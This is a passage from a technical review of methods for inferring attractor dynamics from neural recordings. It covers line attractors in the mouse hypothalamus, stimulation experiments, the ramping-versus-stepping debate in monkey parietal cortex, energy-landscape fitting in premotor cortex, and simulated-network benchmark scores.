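The recordings came from earlier experiments in which a resident male mouse wore a miniature microscope while another male, the intruder, entered its cage. The microscope measured light from a fluorescent protein that brightens when a neuron is active. For each of six mice, Nair and colleagues fitted recurrent switching linear models and chose the smallest one that captured 90% of the variance. The chosen models had seven or eight latent variables and three or four linear regimes. Each model also received the distance between the animals and the angle at which the resident faced the intruder, as a rough measure of what the resident could sense.

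In the regime where attacks were most likely, one latent dimension decayed much more slowly than the rest. The paper gives its time constant as over 100 seconds in the results and over 50 in the abstract. This dimension explained 19.5% of the variance in neural activity, and about a fifth of the neurons contributed to it. On a scale from 0 to 1, its average value was 0.30 while the mouse sniffed the intruder, 0.66 while it mounted him (a mild form of aggression) and 0.82 while it attacked. A threshold on this dimension separated sniffing from attack with an F1 score of 0.89, where 1 would mean no misses and no false alarms. Individual attacks lasted about five seconds, but the regime lasted about 80, so the regime did not just reflect the movements of fighting.

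Two other results supported the idea of a stable aggressive state. Across 14 mice, those with longer time constants spent more of their time attacking (r² = 0.77). The same analysis of another hypothalamic area, the medial preoptic area, found no slow dimension during either mating or fighting, so the method does not produce a line attractor from every recording.

In some sessions, the experimenters removed the first intruder and introduced a second one 30 to 60 seconds later. Activity jumped away from the line and then returned to almost the same point on it. Nair and colleagues treated this as a natural perturbation of the attractor.

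### Other ways to get slow activity

None of these results shows that the VMHvl itself keeps the activity going. Like the area that only follows a one-bit memory stored elsewhere, the VMHvl could respond quickly and follow a signal that builds up during a fight and fades over the next minute or two. That signal might be sensory, such as a lingering smell, or come from another brain region that holds the memory.

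Nair and colleagues checked the inputs they could measure. The animals' positions and movements predicted only 28% of the variance in the slow dimension, and models fitted without these inputs had similar time constants. But a camera can't measure a smell or a signal from another brain region. The second intruder doesn't rule out a slow input signal either, because a region that follows such a signal could also respond briefly to a new arrival and then return to the level set by the signal.

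A feedforward chain is another possibility, since Qian and colleagues obtained a high line attractor score from one. A chain's memory grows with both the number of stages and their time constant, so its plausibility here depends on how slow each stage is. A memory of 100 seconds would take an implausible 5,000 stages with a typical membrane time constant of 20 ms, but only five if each stage had a time constant of 20 seconds.

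The time constant is also hard to estimate precisely. At 15 images per second, a time constant of 50 seconds corresponds to an eigenvalue of 0.9987 and one of 100 seconds to 0.9993, and the encounters between males lasted only about five minutes on average. Nair and colleagues call the attractor "leaky" and acknowledge that a definitive test requires perturbing the neurons. They say perturbation is also needed to determine whether the dynamics arise within the region and whether they depend on input.

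### How certain the slow points are

An ordinary switching model gives one best flow field but doesn't show how well the data determine it. It also changes abruptly from one linear regime to the next, which can produce false oscillations at the borders. Hu, Zoltowski and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Latent Neural Dynamics with Gaussian Process Switching Linear Dynamical Systems*, addressed both problems and reanalyzed the data from one of the mice.

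Their model uses a Gaussian process, which is a probability distribution over functions. Here the functions are flow fields, and the distribution favors fields that are nearly linear within each regime and blend smoothly at the borders. After fitting, the model gives a mean and a variance for the velocity at every latent state. The probability that a state is a slow point is then

```
P(slow at z) = P(|f₁(z)| < ε) × P(|f₂(z)| < ε)
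```

where f₁ and f₂ are the velocities along the two latent dimensions and ε is a small threshold.

The recording covered 104 neurons for about 343 seconds, during which the mouse met two intruders. Hu and colleagues fitted the model with two latent variables and four regimes from five starting points, and kept the fit that best simulated the activity forward in time. They then computed the probability on an 80-by-80 grid of states and found that it was high in a region that matched the line attractor of the original study.

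This makes it unlikely that the slow region came from the abrupt switching of the earlier model, or from a flow field that the data barely constrained. But it is only weak evidence about what caused the slowness. If a hidden signal moved the activity slowly, the velocity at the states the mouse visited really was low, and the model would assign a high probability to slow points there. A longer recording could raise that probability further without making the line attractor any more likely to be real. With only two latent variables, the model also can't represent a long chain. Hu and colleagues note that their approximate inference method tends to underestimate the posterior variance, so the stated probabilities may be overconfident.

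Their test of prediction was fairly lenient too. They simulated activity forward from points in the data they had used for fitting. The new model, the ordinary switching model and a more flexible Gaussian process model did about equally well up to 500 time steps, or 33 seconds, which is shorter than the time constant in question. Over longer periods, the new model beat the ordinary switching model but did slightly worse than the flexible one.

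### Stimulating five neurons at a time

Other researchers had already used light to push activity away from a stable point in the mouse motor cortex. Vinograd, Nair and colleagues (2024), in *Causal evidence of a line attractor encoding an affective state*, were the first to stimulate individual neurons of a continuous attractor in a living mammal, in the VMHvl. The equipment for targeting single neurons requires the mouse's head to be fixed in place, which prevents the mouse from fighting. But VMHvl neurons also respond when a mouse watches other mice fight. In freely moving animals, about 70% of the neurons contributing to the slow dimension were the same for watching and fighting.

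The experiment had four steps:

1. A head-fixed mouse watched an aggressive male meet two intruders in turn, while a microscope recorded its VMHvl neurons.
2. The researchers fitted a switching model with two latent variables, a slow one (x₁) and a fast one (x₂), which took 15 to 20 minutes.
3. They picked the five neurons with the largest weights on x₁ that also responded reliably to light, and another five for x₂.
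4. After removing the other mice, they stimulated one group at a time, in darkness, with two-second pulses of light 20 seconds apart.

Stimulating the x₁ neurons in eight mice raised activity along x₁ further with each of the first three pulses, after which the growth stopped. Between pulses, the activity decayed slowly and did not return to its starting level. Stimulating the x₂ neurons in seven mice raised activity along x₂ briefly after each pulse, before it fell back to baseline. Stimulating randomly chosen neurons with no weight on either dimension did not move activity along either one.

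In the plane of the two latent variables, the x₂ pulses pushed the activity sideways off the line, and it came back to roughly where it had been. Vinograd and colleagues also moved the activity along the line with x₁ pulses before pushing it sideways with x₂ pulses. It returned to the point on the line that the x₁ pulses had moved it to, as a line of stable states predicts. With a single, quickly restoring stable point, it would have gone back to the original baseline.

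The figures show these movements on top of a flow field that the researchers had fitted to the earlier recording, when the mouse was watching a fight. The arrows are therefore predictions of the model under test, not a new measurement of the flow. Part of the agreement is also guaranteed in almost any circuit, because x₁ depends most on the neurons with the largest weights, and exciting those neurons raises x₁.

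The slow decay and the accumulation across pulses are not guaranteed in this way. When Vinograd and colleagues gave the fitted model the same sequence of pulses, it accumulated them much as the mice did, and they report that it explained about 85% of the variance in the stimulation experiments. They had fitted the model to activity without stimulation, so this match is much stronger evidence than a good reconstruction.

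### What the stimulation rules out

A ramping sensory input cannot explain the persistent activity in this experiment, because there were no other mice to see and the activity started with the light and outlasted it. Such an input may still explain why activity rises during a natural encounter. Across mice, the speed of that rise was unrelated to how strongly x₁ neurons influenced one another (r² = 0.01), and Vinograd and colleagues suggest that inputs from outside the VMHvl may drive the rise.

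The results also rule out the possibility that the VMHvl merely copies slow activity from another region, because copied activity would have faded soon after each pulse. But they don't show that the VMHvl maintains the activity alone. The stimulated neurons could excite another region that sends signals back, and the experiment recorded only one part of this possible loop.

A third possible explanation is that each neuron sustains its own activity without help from the network. This is a serious concern because the researchers picked the x₁ neurons for their slow activity, so a slow response to light would not be surprising. Two findings suggest that this explanation is at least incomplete. When mice were alone in their cages, the spontaneous signals of x₁ and x₂ neurons showed no detectable difference in decay rate. Activity also accumulated across pulses in x₁ neurons that the researchers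 had not targeted, even after they excluded every neuron within 50 micrometers of a target.

To measure these influences more directly, Vinograd and colleagues stimulated single neurons. Stimulating one x₁ neuron raised the activity of other x₁ neurons but had little effect on x₂ neurons. In about 36% of pairs of x₁ neurons, the influence was stronger than that of any x₁ neuron on an x₂ neuron.

Mice with larger responses in the untargeted x₁ neurons also had longer time constants while watching fights (r² = 0.87 in eight mice). Vinograd and colleagues interpret this as a link between connection strength and the stability of the attractor. However, they measured each response by the area under its curve, which increases with both strength and duration, so the correlation may partly be between two measures of persistence. Even so, it shows that a time constant estimated from natural activity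 is related to how the same mouse responds to artificial stimulation.

### A line attractor or a feedforward integrator

To explain time constants of 50 to 200 seconds, Vinograd and colleagues simulated a network of 1,000 spiking neurons, 200 of which formed a more densely connected group. When all the connections are excitatory, the longest time constant is again τ/(1 − λ), where τ is now the time constant of transmission between neurons. With fast transmission of 0.1 seconds, a network time constant of 100 seconds requires λ = 0.999, and if the weights are 5% too weak, the network time constant drops to about 2 seconds. With slow transmission of 20 seconds, λ only has to be 0.8, and the same error reduces the network time constant to only 83 seconds.

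In the simulations, only networks with slow transmission matched the data from the mice. At the 36% connection density suggested by the single-neuron experiments, these networks also needed strong, fast inhibition. Neuropeptides, a class of slow chemical signals, could provide the slow transmission. Slow transmission makes a line attractor more credible because it removes the need for finely tuned weights.

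But it also makes a chain more credible, since five stages of 20 seconds could hold a memory for about 100 seconds. If the x₁ neurons were spread over the stages of such a chain, each pulse would add activity that moved down the chain and disappeared after a minute or two, so activity from successive pulses would accumulate. Growth would level off once activity from the earliest pulses began to leave the chain. Vinograd and colleagues instead attribute the levelling off after the third pulse to the finite length of the line attractor. If the x₂ neurons lay outside the chain, stimulating them would cause a brief response and leave the stored total unchanged.

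Even the 36% figure is consistent with both circuits. In a chain of five equally large stages, each neuron can influence every neuron in later stages, directly or indirectly, which amounts to 40% of all pairs when the two directions are counted separately.

Qian and colleagues leave open how precisely a stimulus must be targeted to tell the two circuits apart. Choosing neurons by their weight on x₁ probably isn't precise enough, because the fitted slow dimension of a chain can mix neurons from many stages. The timing of individual neurons' activity would be more informative. In a line attractor, a pulse should leave a fixed pattern of activity across the x₁ neurons that fades as a whole, whereas in a chain, activity should fade in some neurons while others become active. Projecting the activity onto x₁, or averaging over all the untargeted x₁ neurons, hides this difference.

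Stimulating each member of many pairs of neurons in turn could also show whether influence runs in a loop or a pure chain. The feedback that sustains a line attractor has to run in a loop, so neurons that excite others also receive excitation back, whereas influence in a pure chain runs only one way.

The stimulation results are therefore strong evidence that a population in the VMHvl integrates its input and holds the total for tens of seconds. The evidence that a line attractor is the mechanism is weaker.

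### What stimulation can identify in principle

The interventional state space model of Tolle and colleagues offers a more general way to learn from stimulation. Its latent state follows

```
z(t+1) = m(t) ⊙ f(z(t)) + B u(t) + ε(t)
```

- u(t) is the stimulus, which the experimenter knows.
- B determines which latent variables the stimulus reaches, and how strongly.
- m(t) contains a 0 for each latent variable that the stimulus reaches at time t and a 1 for each of the others. The symbol ⊙ means multiplication entry by entry.
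- ε(t) is Gaussian noise of constant covariance.

The zeros in m(t) make the stimulus a "hard" intervention. It replaces a variable's normal update instead of adding to it, so the variable's next value no longer depends on the past.

Without stimulation, and under the conditions given earlier, two models that predict the same data can still differ by an affine map, z′ = Mz + c. Tolle and colleagues prove that hard interventions restrict M much further. Let J be the matrix of slopes of f at some state, and J′ the matrix for the rival model at the corresponding state. Since both models must predict the same average next state without stimulation, J′M = MJ. Now let D be the diagonal matrix with the entries of m on its diagonal, and D′ its counterpart in the rival model. During stimulation, the same argument gives MDJ = D′J′M, which equals D′MJ. If J is invertible at some state, it cancels, and

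```
M D = D′ M
```

Take two latent variables and a stimulus that reaches only the first one in both models. Then D and D′ both have 0 and 1 on the diagonal, and the equation becomes

```
| 0  M₁₂ |     |  0    0  |
| 0  M₂₂ |  =  | M₂₁  M₂₂ |
```

The two sides are equal only if M₁₂ and M₂₁ are both 0. Each variable in the rival model is therefore a rescaled and shifted copy of one true variable. It can't be a mixture of the two true variables, because the stimulus would erase only part of the mixture's past.

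For more latent variables, the theorem requires that for every pair, some stimulation pattern reaches one variable but not the other. The latent variables are then identified up to their order, scale and shift. Five well-chosen on–off patterns can separate up to 32 variables, because each variable can be reached by a different combination of patterns.

When the conditions for the earlier result hold, neither the theorem nor stimulation is needed to determine the type of attractor, because an affine map already preserves the fixed points and time constants. In theory, stimulation adds the ability to identify the individual variables, which makes it possible to predict the effect of new combinations of stimuli. In practice, it also drives the system into states that it would otherwise rarely visit.

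The theorem also doesn't apply to the main mouse experiment, because the pulses evidently added to the ongoing activity instead of replacing the value of x₁. If each pulse had replaced it, the second would have brought x₁ to the same level as the first, and nothing would have accumulated. Tolle and colleagues suggest that silencing neurons with light may come closer to a hard intervention, and their simulations show that the method tolerates softer interventions to some extent. The theorem also assumes that the latent state can take any value under every stimulation pattern, which no real circuit satisfies exactly because firing rates are limited.

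### Simulations and recordings with stimulation

Tolle and colleagues tested their method on three systems, one with a point attractor, one with a line attractor and one with two stable states. These correspond to rival accounts of how the brain makes decisions. For each system, they trained on 40 trials of 20 seconds, observed through ten channels, with pulses of varying strength at irregular times. The best fits of the nonlinear model recovered all three flow fields, but a linear version failed on the system with two stable states.

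In the two-well system, recovery of the latent state depended strongly on the choice of pulses. With the total number of pulses held constant, varying their strength improved recovery the most, and irregular timing also helped. Pulses of equal strength at regular intervals gave the worst results. The mouse experiment mainly used pulses of this kind, although Vinograd and colleagues also tried other laser powers and an interval of eight seconds.

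The true latent state is unknown in real recordings, so prediction from a starting state is a better guide to a model's accuracy than reconstruction. In these simulations, prediction tracked latent accuracy when reconstruction did not. Tolle and colleagues applied the method to recordings from one monkey's prefrontal cortex, with 96 electrodes, 12 stimulation sites and 685 stimulated trials. The nonlinear model predicted the activity better than the linear one, especially on stimulated trials. This suggests that the responses to stimulation are nonlinear, but it doesn't show which attractors the circuit has, if any.

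They also used recordings from electrodes inside the brain of one person with epilepsy. For stimulation sites in the training data, the linear and nonlinear models reconstructed new trials equally well, but the nonlinear model predicted them better from the activity before the pulse. For a site left out of training, the nonlinear model's predictions had a correlation of 0.71 with the recorded responses, compared with 0.37 for the linear model. The theorem doesn't cover stimulation at new sites, so they estimated the effect of stimulating this site from its position. The nearest site in the training data was only 3.5 mm away, and the test included just ten trials.

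## Spike trains that fit several energy landscapes equally well

Few laboratories can stimulate neurons chosen from a fitted model, so most claims about latent dynamics rest on recordings alone. These claims depend heavily on which models the researchers compare. One example is the long dispute over the lateral intraparietal area (LIP), a region of the monkey's parietal cortex whose neurons change their firing while the animal decides where to look.

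### Ramps or steps in parietal cortex

In the usual task, a monkey watches a cloud of moving dots, decides which way most of them are moving, and reports the direction by looking at one of two targets. Each LIP neuron responds to one part of the visual field. Averaged over many trials, its firing rate climbs gradually before the monkey chooses a target in that part of the field and falls gradually before the opposite choice. Stronger motion makes the slope steeper. Many researchers concluded that the neuron adds up evidence until it reaches a threshold.

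But a neuron's average firing rate can ramp even if its rate doesn't ramp on any single trial. Suppose the rate jumps from 20 to 40 spikes per second in each of ten trials, at a different time in each. The average across trials then rises in ten steps of 2 spikes per second, which looks like a ramp.

Latimer, Yates and colleagues (2015), in *Single-trial spike trains in parietal cortex reveal discrete steps during decision-making*, therefore fitted two models to the single-trial spikes of 40 LIP neurons whose average responses ramped:

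- In the ramping model, the firing rate follows a random walk with a constant drift that depends on the motion. If it reaches an upper bound, it stays there.
- In the stepping model, the rate starts at an intermediate level and jumps at most once, at a random time, to a high or a low level. The motion affects the timing and direction of the jump.

In both models, spikes occur at random at the current firing rate (a Poisson process). Latimer and colleagues compared the models using the deviance information criterion (DIC), a score that improves as a model makes the observed spikes more probable and worsens as the model becomes more flexible. Stepping scored better for 31 of the 40 neurons. Differences of more than 10 points, usually considered strong evidence, favored stepping for 25 neurons and ramping for 6. The median difference was 22.1 points.

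Average firing rates hardly distinguished the models, since the stepping model explained 94% of their variance and the ramping model 78%. The variability of the spike counts distinguished them much better, with an R² of 0.40 for stepping and −0.49 for ramping, which is worse than predicting a constant. The direction of the inferred step also predicted the monkey's choice better than the spike count did, although neither model was fitted using the choices.

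### What the ramping model lacked

The ramping model had an upper bound but no lower one. When the motion pointed away from a neuron's target, the random walk could drift far below zero, and the model converted any negative value to a firing rate of almost zero. Real LIP neurons level off at about 10 spikes per second on such trials. *Cause for pause before leaping to conclusions about stepping* (Zylberberg and Shadlen, 2016) argues that this difference determined the result of the comparison between the ramping and stepping models.

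A neuron firing at 10 spikes per second produces about five spikes in the last 500 ms of a trial. If a model puts the rate at 0.5 spikes per second instead, those five spikes become nearly 28,000 times less probable, which raises the model's DIC by about 20 points. One such trial would offset almost all of the median DIC difference between the two models.

The fitted ramping models avoided this penalty by making the rate decline too gradually and, on some trials, rise when it should have fallen. Using the published parameters, Zylberberg and Shadlen found that more than 20% of simulated trials with strong motion away from the target still reached the upper bound. Mixing very high and very low rates also inflates the variance, so the poor fit to the variance may be another result of the missing bound.

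They then tested the comparison on simulated spikes from a ramping process. It correctly selected ramping in 31 of 32 datasets generated with the original ramping model, but strongly favored stepping when they added a constant 10 spikes per second to the same firing rates. Latimer and colleagues had validated their method with simulations that lacked this added firing, which could not reveal the problem because the simulated neurons fell almost silent where real ones keep firing.

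The recordings showed the same pattern. Model comparison favored ramping for five of the nine neurons with a fitted low rate below 2 spikes per second, but for only four of the other 31.

Shadlen, Kiani and colleagues (2016) raised a separate objection about timing in a technical comment in *Science*. They estimated that the monkey used only about 70 to 310 ms of the motion, while trials lasted 500 to 1,000 ms. If the monkey began weighing the evidence at different moments on different trials, the stepping model could fit this by shifting its jump times, but the ramping model had to start at a fixed time. They also cited experiments in which a monkey saw a sequence of shapes, each favoring one target. LIP neurons changed their firing rate several times in a single trial, which a model with one jump cannot reproduce.

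Latimer and colleagues replied in the same journal (2016) that these points concerned other tasks and possible extensions of the standard models, and so did not affect what they had reported. This is a fair defense of the comparison they ran, but the extensions matter a great deal to the question readers mostly wanted answered, which was whether LIP neurons ramp or step.

In *Discrete stepping and nonlinear ramping dynamics underlie spiking*, Zoltowski and colleagues (2019) tested variants of the stepping and ramping models. When they allowed non-Poisson spiking, the stepping model still accounted for more neurons. When they also gave the ramping model a baseline firing rate and a response that flattens at high rates, it accounted for roughly as many neurons as the stepping model. But for many neurons, this ramping model needed so much noise in its random walk that its trajectories were no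 longer clearly different from steps, so the two labels may describe much the same activity.

Recording one neuron at a time also can't establish how the population behaves. As Latimer and colleagues pointed out, many neurons that step at different moments of the same trial would add up to a ramp. Steinemann, Stine and colleagues (2024), in *Direct observation of the neural computations underlying a single decision*, recorded many LIP neurons at once and found that population activity on single trials fits gradual, noisy accumulation. Talluri and Nienborg (2024), in *Tracking the evolution of a single choice*, consider the simultaneous recordings further evidence for accumulation. The recordings are good evidence about the population, but accumulation in the population doesn't imply that every neuron ramps.

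### Letting the data choose the landscape

Comparing two models can only show which of the two fits better, and both may be wrong. Genkin and Engel (2020), in *Moving beyond generalization to accurate interpretation of flexible models*, used a model that can take a wide range of shapes instead. Its latent state is a single number x that moves with noise on an energy landscape Φ, called the potential:

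```
dx/dt = −D dΦ/dx + √(2D) ξ(t)
λ(t)  = f(x(t))
```

The first term pushes x downhill, and D sets the strength of the white noise ξ(t). The function f converts x into a firing rate λ, and spikes follow a Poisson process at that rate. In the main simulations, Genkin and Engel supplied f and D and estimated only Φ.

A well in the landscape is an attractor, because x returns to the bottom after a small disturbance. For the one-bit memory, Φ is proportional to x⁴/4 − x²/2, which has wells at −1 and +1 and a hump at 0. A straight slope gives a constant drift, as in the ramping model. Separate wells with sudden crossings between them behave much like steps. The landscape can also take intermediate shapes that neither ramping nor stepping describes.

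Genkin and Engel fitted Φ by gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts the landscape slightly to make the recorded spikes more probable. On simulated data, the procedure found the true landscape after some iterations but then added wells and bumps that did not exist, because it was fitting chance patterns in a limited number of spikes. When they generated fresh data for every iteration, which mimics an unlimited recording, the fit settled on the true landscape.

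So these landscapes are identifiable in principle, unlike the feedforward chain, where recording the same few neurons for longer does not remove the error. However, it is difficult to know when to stop fitting the model.

### Why the best held-out score is a poor guide

Stopping at the model that best predicts held-out data, the usual safeguard, works only if false wells in the landscape make predictions clearly worse. In the simulations, the held-out likelihood rose quickly and then stayed almost flat while the landscape gained more and more false features. The overfitted models also generated spike trains whose averages and correlations were almost indistinguishable from those of the true model.

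Here the likelihood averages over every path that x could take under the fitted landscape, so it tests the landscape itself, unlike the case in which an encoder compensates for a bad flow field by reading the whole recording. A wrong landscape can still fit well because small false features barely change the predictions. If x has time to settle, the probability of finding it at any state is proportional to exp(−Φ), so a false well 0.1 deep makes x only about 10% more likely to be at the bottom than it would be without the well. This difference is even harder to detect because neighboring states produce similar firing rates and the spikes sample those rates sparsely. A researcher who reads wells as attractors would nevertheless report an extra stable state.

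The held-out trials are noisy too. If the models along the plateau differ by one point in expected score, but noise in the held-out trials shifts the differences between them by three, then noise largely determines which model scores best. Genkin and Engel repeated their simulation with new training and held-out data from the same true landscape. On some samples the model with the best held-out score closely matched the truth, and on others it had false features. More data made these errors less common, but they remained frequent with realistic amounts, and standard ways of discouraging complex models did not solve the problem.

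### Selecting the features that recur

Genkin and Engel's remedy relies on the fact that true features should appear in every sample of data, whereas noise differs from sample to sample. Gradient descent may find the same feature after 200 iterations on one sample and 600 on another, so they match models by complexity instead of by iteration number.

Their measure of complexity is the negative entropy of the model's trajectories, or how far the paths of x depart from free diffusion on a flat landscape. For tasks in which each trial ends with a decision, it is

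```
M = ∫ p₀(x) ln[p₀(x)/p₀ᴿ(x)] dx  +  (D/4) ∫∫ F(x)² p(x,t) dx dt
```

Here p₀ is the distribution of starting states, p₀ᴿ is a uniform distribution, F = −dΦ/dx is the force, and p(x,t) is the probability of being at x at time t. A flat landscape with uniform starting states has M = 0. Steep slopes and deep wells raise M, especially at values that x takes often.

Genkin, Shenoy and colleagues (2025), in *The dynamics and geometry of choice in the premotor cortex*, describe the whole procedure:

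1. Split the trials into two halves, one with the even-numbered trials and one with the odd-numbered trials.
2. Run gradient descent on each half separately for 5,000 passes through the data and keep the sequence of models.
3. Calculate M for every model, and pair models of about equal M from the two halves.
4. Measure how much the paired models differ in the distribution of x over time. The measure, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, is zero for identical distributions.
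5. Select the most complex pair whose divergence is no more than 0.0015.

As M increases, the paired landscapes first agree and then diverge, because each half adds its own false features. Genkin and colleagues set the cutoff of 0.0015 by checking which value recovered the truth in simulated data, so its reliability depends on how closely those simulations resemble the recordings.

### Two wells in visual cortex

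Genkin and Engel applied an earlier form of this procedure to recordings from the visual cortex of monkeys keeping their eyes still. Activity there switches spontaneously between episodes of vigorous and faint spiking. Earlier researchers had fitted one model with abrupt switches and another with smooth fluctuations. Both could divide the recording into episodes, but neither could show whether the activity fluctuated around one attractor or moved between two.

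The models with the best held-out scores differed between samples of the data, while the models chosen for consistency matched and had two wells. Genkin and Engel also fitted each recording channel separately and found similar landscapes, as one would expect if the method works, because the episodes are largely synchronous across the population. These results make two preferred levels of activity quite credible. They don't locate the cause of the switching, though, since a signal arriving from another area could move the activity between the same two levels.

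### A slope and a barrier in premotor cortex

In the 2025 study, Genkin and colleagues again examined decisions. Two monkeys looked at a checkerboard of red and green squares and touched the target that matched the more common color. The researchers used 16-channel electrodes to record from the dorsal premotor cortex, which helps to prepare arm movements. They selected 128 neurons or small clusters of neurons from one monkey and 88 from the other; the counts below treat each cluster as one neuron. They also selected 15 sessions per monkey in which they had recorded at least three of the selected neurons at once.

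They estimated the landscape, the noise and the starting states together, along with a separate function f for each neuron that could rise, fall or do both as x changed. The earlier ramping and stepping models allowed a neuron's rate only to rise or only to fall with the latent state. The added flexibility matters because many premotor neurons have average responses that are neither ramps nor steps.

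Of the 184 neurons and 24 sessions left after excluding poor fits, 168 neurons and 22 sessions had landscapes that kept the same form under all four combinations of difficulty and correct side. The landscape sloped down almost linearly toward the correct choice and had a single barrier on the way to the wrong one. Activity can move smoothly to its end point on a correct trial, but noise has to push it over the barrier to cause an error. Easier checkerboards gave steeper slopes and higher barriers. This shape differs from both a pure ramp and a set of steps, and replacing it with a straight slope made the fit significantly worse.

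Several results suggest that x tracks the decision. Genkin and colleagues fitted the models without giving them the monkeys' choices, yet the models predicted those choices with a median accuracy across sessions of 90% in one monkey and 73% in the other. In both animals, they were more accurate than a standard decoder trained on the choices. The spike variability that the single-neuron models left unexplained also correlated with a separate estimate of how irregular each neuron's spiking is (r = 0.80 and 0.73).

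A stricter test was to predict each neuron's activity from the other neurons recorded with it. These predictions were better than those from the neuron's own average response in the first monkey, but the advantage was not statistically significant in the second (p = 0.07). The evidence that the whole population shares one decision variable is therefore stronger in the first monkey.

Genkin and colleagues interpret the barrier as a sign of competing attractors. They simulated a well-known network in which two groups of excitatory neurons compete through shared inhibition, and their method recovered a similar landscape from its spikes. They also built a low-rank network that spreads the same dynamics over neurons with many different response patterns, as in the recordings. Both networks are possible explanations, so the landscape constrains the dynamics but does not identify the wiring. The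 result also does not settle the dispute over LIP, because it comes from another brain area and a task with a static stimulus.

### Errors that every sample shares

Comparing samples removes errors that differ between samples. An error that comes from the model's assumptions or the way the experiment was done will appear in the fits to both halves of the data, so the procedure won't remove it.

When neurons in a feedforward chain are missing from the data, long recordings of the same few neurons all lead to the same false connection. The better two of these recordings agreed, the more confident a researcher would be in that connection. Giving a model too many latent dimensions can also produce false features that recur.

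The LIP dispute shows that even data from different laboratories may not help distinguish the models. Latimer and colleagues had also analyzed 16 neurons from an older experiment in which the monkeys responded whenever they were ready. The stepping model fit 12 of the neurons better, which seemed to replicate the result. Zylberberg and Shadlen then randomly removed spikes to lower each neuron's firing by its fitted low rate, while keeping the time course of the average. Five neurons switched from stepping to ramping and one switched the other way, so the ramping model now fit eight of the 16 better. The missing lower bound had probably biased both analyses in the same direction.

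Genkin and colleagues describe a similar danger in their method. A trial in their task ends when x reaches a boundary, so the calculation must count only the paths that first reach a boundary at that moment. Omitting this condition produces false features in the landscape. Comparing odd trials with even ones would probably not reveal these features, because all the trials end in the same way.

Some bad models passed the consistency test. For one neuron and two sessions, the procedure selected overfitted landscapes with wells about ten times deeper than usual. These models implied reaction times of about 10 ms, compared with about 500 ms in the monkeys, even though their likelihoods were similar on training and held-out data. For another 21 neurons and three sessions, the landscape tilted toward the same choice whichever answer was correct, so the model had missed the decision signal. Genkin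 and colleagues recognized the overfitted models by their extreme parameters, such as firing rates of hundreds of spikes per second, and the others by the unchanging tilt. The consistency test doesn't check for either sign, so a researcher has to look for both separately.

The procedure can also reject real features. For ten neurons and one session, the landscapes fitted to the two halves of the data favored different choices. Their divergence rose early, and the rule selected a model too simple to contain all the features the halves shared. A weak feature can look like noise if it is clear in only one half of the data.

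A false feature may also recur because every fit uses the same data. Rosinski and colleagues fitted their Gaussian process model to recordings from the anterior lateral motor cortex of mice that had to remember a tone for two seconds before licking left or right. The fitted flow field appeared to have two attractors, one for each choice, as researchers had proposed from earlier experiments. But one fixed point looked wrong to Rosinski and colleagues, and it reappeared whenever they refitted the model with a different random seed. They suggest that the dataset, with 59 neurons and 163 trials, may have been too small to locate the fixed points reliably.

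A random seed determines where the fitting starts and other chance choices during it. Agreement across seeds therefore shows that the result does not depend on a particular start. Other trials might still give a different result, because every run can fit the same chance patterns in the same 163 trials. Genkin and Engel's procedure would at least reveal a fixed point that came from such patterns, provided each half of this small dataset still constrained the model.

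Another possible cause, which neither kind of agreement would reveal, is the number of fixed points. The fixed points are parameters of this model, and Rosinski and colleagues gave every fit exactly three, the natural number for two attractors with a saddle between them. If the data determine the positions of only two, the model must still include a third somewhere, and new seeds or new trials would not change that. Rosinski and colleagues propose starting with more fixed points than necessary and letting the fitting procedure remove those that the data do not support.

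Despite the questionable fixed point, the model used the first 0.4 seconds of activity to predict lick direction on held-out trials about as well as a rival Gaussian process method. Predicting left or right mainly requires the activity to end up on the correct side, and a misplaced fixed point elsewhere in the flow field need not change that.

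## Simulated memory networks and the features a fitted model invents

A fitted model can contain latent dimensions that have no effect on the activity it predicts. Recordings provide no direct evidence against these dimensions, so the dimensions can contain attractors that the real circuit lacks. Versteeg and colleagues built their toolkit partly to detect these invented features. *Computation-through-Dynamics Benchmark* (Versteeg, McCart and colleagues, 2025) presented an earlier version with three simulated tasks, and the 2026 version has five. In two of the five, the network has to store a memory, either as three bits or as the timing of an oscillation.

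### From a trained network to a score

When Versteeg and colleagues fit a model to spikes simulated from a trained network, they set aside some of the neurons and some of the trials. The model receives the spikes of the remaining neurons and predicts the firing rates of every neuron, including those set aside. They score its predictions only on the trials they set aside.

Two of the toolkit's scores compare the fitted model with the truth, so they work only in simulations:

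```
Rate R²  = Σᵢ Var(nᵢ) · R²(nᵢ, n̂ᵢ) / Σᵢ Var(nᵢ)
State R² = Σⱼ Var(ẑⱼ) · R²(ẑⱼ, (A z + b)ⱼ) / Σⱼ Var(ẑⱼ)
```

Here nᵢ is the true firing rate of neuron i, z is the true latent state, and a hat marks the fitted model's version of each. R² is the share of variance explained, so 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than predicting the average. Rate R² measures reconstruction. State R² measures what Versteeg and colleagues call simplicity, using the affine map (A and b) that best predicts the fitted latent state from the true one.

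State R² falls when a fitted model adds false variables, but not when it omits real ones. Suppose the true latent state has two unrelated variables with equal variance. A fitted model that contains only one of them has a perfect State R² of 1, although it reconstructs the rates poorly. A fitted model that contains both, plus an unrelated third variable of the same variance, has a State R² of 2/3. A good model therefore needs both a high State R² and accurate rate reconstruction.

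The other two scores don't require the truth, so researchers can also use them on real recordings. Co-smoothing measures how well the model predicts the neurons whose spikes it did not receive:

```
co-smoothing = [L(n̂; y) − L(n̄; y)] / (number of spikes · ln 2)
```

L is the log-likelihood of these neurons' spikes y, assuming Poisson firing, and n̄ is each neuron's mean rate. The score is in bits per spike and is often low even for excellent models. For example, if a neuron spends half its time at 10 spikes per second and half at 30, a model with exactly the right rates scores only about 0.19.

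Pei, Ye and colleagues (2021) made co-smoothing a common standard when they used it in *Neural Latents Benchmark '21* to rank models on recordings from several areas of the monkey brain. They chose it because it places few restrictions on the form of the model, and they left measures of interpretability to future work. Large neural networks mostly scored best. On the main motor cortex dataset, a version of LFADS scored 0.346 and a switching linear model scored 0.219. Versteeg and colleagues warn that relying on a single score can lead researchers to improve the score instead of their understanding of the brain.

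Cycle-consistency is the toolkit's substitute for State R² when the truth is unknown. It measures how well one can work backward from the model's predicted rates to its latent state:

```
cycle-consistency = 1 − Σⱼ wⱼ (ẑⱼ − z̃ⱼ)² / Σⱼ wⱼ (ẑⱼ − z̄ⱼ)²
```

The sums also run over time. To get the regenerated state z̃, one fits a linear map from the latent state to the logarithms of the predicted rates, drops the directions that barely affect the rates, and inverts what remains. z̄ is the average latent state, and the weights wⱼ are proportional to each variable's variance. If part of the latent state does not affect the predicted rates, z̃ lacks that part and the score falls.

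### Why an invisible dimension costs nothing

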